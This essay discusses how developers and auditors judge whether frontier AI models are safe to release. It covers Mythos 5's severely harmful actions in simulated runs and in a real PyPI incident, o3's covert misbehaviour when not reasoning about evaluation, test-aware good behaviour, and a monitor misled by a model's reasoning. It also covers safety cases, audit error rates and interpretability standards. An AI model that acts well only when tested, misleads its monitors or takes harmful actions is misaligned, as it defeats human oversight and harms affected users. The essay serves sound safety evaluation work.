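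Some evidence points to improved alignment. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that reward respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored 4. The comparison is good because the two models shared most of their training. But the scores came from simulated tests, which the exercises might also have taught the model to recognise.

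Anthropic's own simulations support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models concluded less often that their surroundings were fake, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm. The second difference suggests that changes in what the models believed was real don't fully explain the drop in harm, though a model that suspects an alignment test also has a reason to hold back.

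Two kinds of test recognition probably have opposite effects here. Recognising that the other people are simulated may lead a model to attack because nobody would be hurt, while recognising that its alignment is being tested may lead it to refrain because it would be judged. If researchers suppressed a single signal that mixed the two, the effects could cancel out, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that recognition doesn't matter.

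Internal evidence could separate the explanations if the team first found a signal for "someone is testing my alignment" that didn't also respond to simulated surroundings. It would then run the same scenarios under three conditions:

- It leaves the model alone and records the signal. If alignment improved, attacks should be rare even in runs where the signal is low.
- It suppresses the signal. Attacks should stay rare if alignment improved, and rise if the model was behaving well because it recognised the test.
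- It pushes the activations equally far in random directions. Attacks should stay rare on either explanation, so a rise would mean that the intervention is disrupting the model.

Suppose Opus 5.5 attacked in none of 300 ordinary runs, 90 of 300 with the signal suppressed, and 3 of 300 with random directions suppressed instead. In at least those 90 runs, its restraint would then seem to depend mostly on the signal. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, so a rise to 30% would suggest that both explanations are partly right. If attacks didn't rise, the team would have to check that the suppression had worked, for instance by asking the model afterwards what the exercise was for.

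### When a second method is really a second check

Corroboration means checking a finding with another method that wouldn't fail for the same reason. Suppose two methods each give a false reading in 10% of cases, and a shared cause makes both fail in 8% of cases. Both are then wrong in about 8% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

A model's written reasoning and its answers to questions make a weak pair of evidence, because both depend on the model describing itself accurately. The model's account can mislead a check that relies on it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it read the model's reasoning alongside them, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when it read the actions without the reasoning.

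An NLA and the T-lens are somewhat more independent, since an NLA produces whole descriptions and the T-lens compares activations with averages for single words. Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that a concept is present in the activations. But both could detect "real" because the model was processing text about real websites, in which case their agreement wouldn't show what the model believed. A replay in which researchers change the evidence and observe the model's actions doesn't share this weakness, but it has others, such as an unrealistic simulation.

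The explanation for the language-switching case was better corroborated because the NLA reading, the edited prompt and the training data could each have contradicted it in a different way. A claim that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so would need similarly varied evidence, such as an NLA reading, a controlled suppression experiment, and a change in behaviour when researchers remove the signs of a test.

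Evaluations by two organisations can also share a weakness. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify its results. The UK institute used Opus 5, one of the models it tested, to run its simulations and classify what happened. Its simulation tool was a version of Anthropic's Petri. The two organisations' agreement that Mythos 5 was unusually aggressive is still convincing, because the incidents really happened and the differences between models were large. Their agreement is weaker support for finer judgements, such as whether a passage of reasoning contains an invalid excuse.

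### Findings that only the developer can check

Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can examine its account of what Mythos 5 did and wrote. It also agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. In the UK case, a few researchers at both the institute and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute ran its own replays.

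The internal readings are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic released code for training NLAs and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can study how often the method produces fabricated content. But they can't repeat the readings on Mythos 5 without its activations, and Anthropic's description of the agreement with METR doesn't mention weights or activations. Outsiders can reread the 234 places where the model called its environment simulated, but they have to rely on Anthropic's report for the 44 where the NLA indicated otherwise.

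Some evidence about training is also available only to the developer. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Only Anthropic had both versions, so nobody else could have compared them before the release.

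## How much evidence a decision to deploy requires

Evidence is usually incomplete when a release is due, as it was when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The developer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, given what the model will be used for and how much harm it could cause.

### The parts of a safety case

In other industries this judgement goes into a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. A safety case uses an argument to connect a claim to evidence, and it holds only for a stated setting. A simple one for the model under test might look like this:

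- Claim: the model will not sabotage the code it writes.
- Setting: the current version, used by the company's own programmers, with no access to live systems.
- Evidence: it sabotaged nothing in 10,000 test tasks, and it behaved the same when testers suppressed its test-recognition signal.
- Argument: the tasks resemble the programmers' real work, and the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising a test, so it should behave the same way at work.

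If the company later lets the model change live systems, the evidence stays the same but a single lapse could do far more damage, so the company needs a new safety case.

The internal finding here, that suppressing the signal changed nothing, is one of several pieces of evidence. Anthropic used interpretability in a similar way in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Among other things, Anthropic claimed that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. It supported this claim with exploratory interpretability work and with tests of the model's reliability, its ability to sabotage and its awareness of evaluations. If the interpretability work turned out to be wrong, the claim would have less support but might still be justified.

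An internal finding can also be the main support for a safety case, as in one of Grosse's three sketches. The other two rely on controlling the model and on analysing its incentives, respectively. Grosse said that none of the three fully addresses the risk of sabotage. A case that relies mainly on interpretability has to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, so it is only as good as the search for that mechanism.

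Testers need much less evidence to doubt the results of another test. If a probe suggests that a model recognised 30% of its tests as tests, the testers should put less weight on the results even if they aren't sure the probe is right, because writing more realistic tests and running them again takes relatively little effort.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. They mainly object that researchers start these cases too late, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because test flights went well. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published case that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk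 of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers call the result of such shortcuts "paper safety", a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

Mythos 5 shows why the complaint about timing matters. If the case had started with training, Anthropic would have had to explain why it left out the early exercises in respecting limits and what would replace them.

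But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load a wing can bear, while nobody can calculate what a change in training will do to a model's motives. The argument for deploying a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions once the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest that this helps with catastrophic risks, where the possible harm can seem infinite, but it is hard to see how, because no precaution is disproportionate if it might prevent infinite harm. To apply the principle, someone has to put a finite figure on the harm and estimate how likely it is.

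### What an audit result does to the odds

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden defect, and that an audit catches 75% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | Clean audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

An alarm raises the chance of a defect from 10% to 75/120, or about 63%. A clean audit lowers it to 25/880, or about 3%.

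Whether 3% is low enough depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of holding back a sound model, H the harm from releasing a defective one, and p the chance of a defect. Releasing the model has a lower expected cost than holding it back if pH is less than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p < C / (C + H)

If H is 100 times C, p has to be below about 1%, and a clean audit doesn't lower it that far. To do so with the same rate of false alarms, the audit would have to catch about 91.5% of defects.

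This is a reason to hold alarms and clearances to different standards. An alarm only has to justify a closer look. The NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's language switching, for example, only had to lead researchers to the faulty training data. A clearance ends the search, so a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the model has done some damage.

The argument depends partly on the audit's error rates. Suppose the audit instead catches 95% of defects but wrongly flags 25% of sound models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a defect to 0.7%, which meets the 1% standard, while an alarm raises it only to 30%. So internal evidence isn't necessarily better at raising alarms than at clearing models. Current tools do seem to miss many defects, though, as the hidden-objective audits showed.

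Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on could also do harm, and in the original example 45 of the 120 alarms are false. An alarm may therefore be reliable enough to justify an investigation but not a withdrawal.

The evidence required also depends on what the developer would do without an audit. If H is only five times C, the limit is about 17%, so the developer would release even an unaudited model, with its 10% chance of a defect. A clean audit then wouldn't change the decision, but an alarm could, so the alarm needs to be reliable.

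Clearances are easier to game than alarms. Suppose a developer can run the audit three times and report only the best result. If the errors are independent, 58% of defective models will get at least one clean result, as will nearly all sound ones. A model reported as clean then has a 6% chance of being defective, about twice the chance after a single clean audit. A safety case should therefore list every audit the developer ran.

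### Whether release should require internal evidence

Some people think that developers shouldn't release powerful models without evidence from the models' internals that they are safe. The best argument for this is that behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it detects a test, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this limitation as a problem of identifiability.

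Evidence that a model is safe to deploy can also come from outside the model. A model that is too weak to carry out serious sabotage is safe in that respect whatever its motives. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), early cases about sabotage may rely heavily on such limits. A developer can also restrict what a model can access and review its work. These arguments get weaker as models become more capable. Mythos 5 has already entered a real company's database, so a developer can't argue that a model like it is incapable of causing harm.

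Requiring evidence from a model's internals could also backfire by encouraging developers to document safety they haven't established. Current methods miss so much that a search that finds no problems proves little. A careful developer would have to admit this, while a careless one could present the same search as proof of safety.

### The open-box dispute

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reject the requirement for internal evidence. They agree that such evidence is relevant to deployment, but consider it a fallacy to make it the deciding condition. They argue that it is unnecessary when people can check a system's outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes. Their main analogy is with surgeons. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of their cognition, relying instead on training, exams, records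 of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's authority to operate.

Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for a deployment:

- Its authorisation covers a particular use, not the model in general.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is accountable for it.
- People affected by its decisions can get reasons and appeal.
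- The deployer has decided in advance what would lead it to restrict or withdraw the system.

The first condition reflects how uneven AI abilities are. In an experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but those who used it for one task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it isn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

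VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Strength on one condition therefore can't make up for a missing one. Even a perfect score only allows the responsible institution to consider the deployment. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a prospective study of how they performed after release. Their standard would block the other 630 for that omission alone.

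The comparison with surgeons works less well for a model that may behave well only because it is being tested. A surgeon would very rarely hide bad intentions through years of supervised practice, and she can treat only so many patients before the results show. Copies of one model can work for millions of people at once, all with the same hidden defect. Monitoring a model and withdrawing it when problems appear is good protection against a small, steady number of misdiagnoses, but it comes too late if the first failure is irreversible.

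Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that only interpretability can detect deceptive objectives. They accept that interpretability is plausibly the most direct signal of such objectives, and that internal evidence is necessary "where it is the uniquely reliable signal". This is a large concession, because those are the cases that worry people who want to require internal evidence.

They add that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it, and cite the medical study by Basu and colleagues. But a developer that finds a deceptive objective can decide not to release the model, even if it can't correct the objective.

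### Evidence that outsiders will believe

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade people on its own. Suppose a deception probe gives high readings whenever a model is offered a fake opportunity to escape, but the model never does anything people can recognise as bad. Greenblatt doubts this would convince enough people to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had very strong theoretical and experimental support. He thinks the evidence has to be based at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

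He still sees several uses for internal methods. They could lead researchers to an input that makes the model visibly misbehave, although a hard enough search might make any model look bad. They could also help show whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Employees who trust the method could tighten their precautions. A company could also commit in advance to act on a particular reading, so that people agree on the standard before anyone knows which model it would stop.

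One objection is that people often accept evidence they can't follow themselves. Few jurors understand the chemistry of a DNA test, but courts accept the results because laboratories have measured how often the tests go wrong. People might come to trust deception probes in the same way if researchers could measure the probes' error rates on real cases, but so far most of the known cases of deception are ones that researchers created.

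Good behaviour in tests can also be convincing but misleading, because a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being evaluated, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The ordinary test results were easy to understand but made the model look safer than it was.

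Greenblatt's argument is therefore more convincing for alarms than for clearances. An alarm is much harder to dismiss when it leads investigators to visible misbehaviour, but a clean behavioural record may convince everyone that a model is safe when it is not.

### Two proposed standards for interpretability claims

If internal evidence is to count at all, people need some way to tell good evidence from bad. Barez and colleagues propose assessing it along five dimensions:

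| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to components match their real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
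| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation, minus accuracy without it |

They want researchers to define the model and behaviour first, choose baselines such as random directions, vary the seeds and settings, and report the results on all five dimensions, including the unfavourable ones.

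Specificity, the newest of these ideas, is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose that ablating a test-recognition direction changes the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, accuracy in maths by 10 and accuracy in translation by 10. The specificity is 30/50, or 60%. If the team adds five more controls that each change by 2 points, the specificity falls to 50%, although the direction is the same. The team should therefore choose the controls before running the experiment.

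*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine form could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which wouldn't. Both readings can be tested, and both could hold up in repeated experiments on similar data. Researchers can tell which is right only by testing new kinds of sentence for which the two readings predict different results. The paper therefore treats falsifiability and reproducibility as minimum conditions, and relies on prediction to justify acting on a claim.

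They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. Probes do best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders get two maybes but fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable and possibly reproducible but not predictive. Attention maps, which show the parts of the input a model draws on, fail all three. These judgements are about whole families of methods, so a particular probe could do much better or worse.

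The two standards overlap, since stability is close to reproducibility and both give weight to predictions about new inputs. Fazl Barez is an author of both, so their agreement isn't independent. The five dimensions are more useful for planning an experiment because they come with measures. The shorter test puts more emphasis on unfamiliar inputs, which matter most for a release decision. Either standard would work better if researchers also disclosed their causal assumptions.

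Neither standard establishes how much evidence is enough. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for their measures may be arbitrary and need calibrating. The audit calculation also requires an estimate of how often the method misses a dangerous model, which neither standard provides directly. A method could score well on all five dimensions for one mechanism and still miss another.

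### What companies and regulators ask for

Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring evidence from inside the model. The company plans to carry out alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. In October 2026, when Anthropic retired a related goal from its public roadmap, it reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of these assessments.

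The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. It sets no fixed standard for that argument because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations or precautions will be needed. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that the company decides whether its own argument is good enough. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do make the final decision. Anthropic answers that third parties should eventually judge such arguments for the whole industry.

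For now, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers models that have reached the research-automation threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and some answers to their questions. The rules on what they receive don't cover weights or activations, so reviewers can criticise the reasoning about an internal finding but can't necessarily repeat the experiment.

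*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). Such conclusions can change within months. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low in February 2026 to low in August.

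Company policies also influence the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about testing. Developers who sign it must evaluate systemic risks with high scientific rigour, minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Adequate access for a developer's own evaluators can include the model's activations where appropriate. These rules make evidence from model internals more likely, but they don't require a particular interpretability result before release.

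Industry-specific rules mostly require other kinds of evidence. Konrad and colleagues mention FDA guidance on whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, a New York City law that bars automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and a US requirement to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. None of these would reveal a model that behaves well only in tests.

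### What outside evaluators can inspect

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. Black-box evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box evaluators also get limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box evaluators can inspect all the internals and train the model further. At each higher level, evaluators would also get more information about the model.

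Outside evaluators need time as well as access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outside team with full access to the activations might spend most of a week just choosing layers and building probes.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access to test for loss of control. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at a rate of 0.8%. An outsider who could only read the model's reasoning would have missed most of these signs. Apollo Research wants evaluators to get activations, raw reasoning, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that outsiders should be able to suppress test recognition if the developer does so in its own tests, and that they should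 get access equivalent to that of the developer's staff unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Apollo Research evaluates models for developers, so it has an interest in better access. Its evidence supports some requests more than others. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's written reasoning, but not access to its activations. Apollo's claim that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs would need testing for each detector, since training against a detector can make it unreliable.

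Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. They think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface without holding the weights.

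An outside audit adds less evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the developer's audit. In the earlier example, an outside team could repeat the audit with the same error rates. Two clean audits would then lower the chance of a defect to about 0.8%, which meets the 1% standard, if the two teams' errors are independent. The chance would stay at about 3% if both teams make exactly the same errors. An outside team that uses the developer's direction to suppress test recognition will also be affected by any fault in that direction. With access to the model's activations, the team could look for its own direction.

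Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

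They also recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one stops being true. For example, a finding that a model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test might expire when the developer trains the model further or gives it access to live systems.
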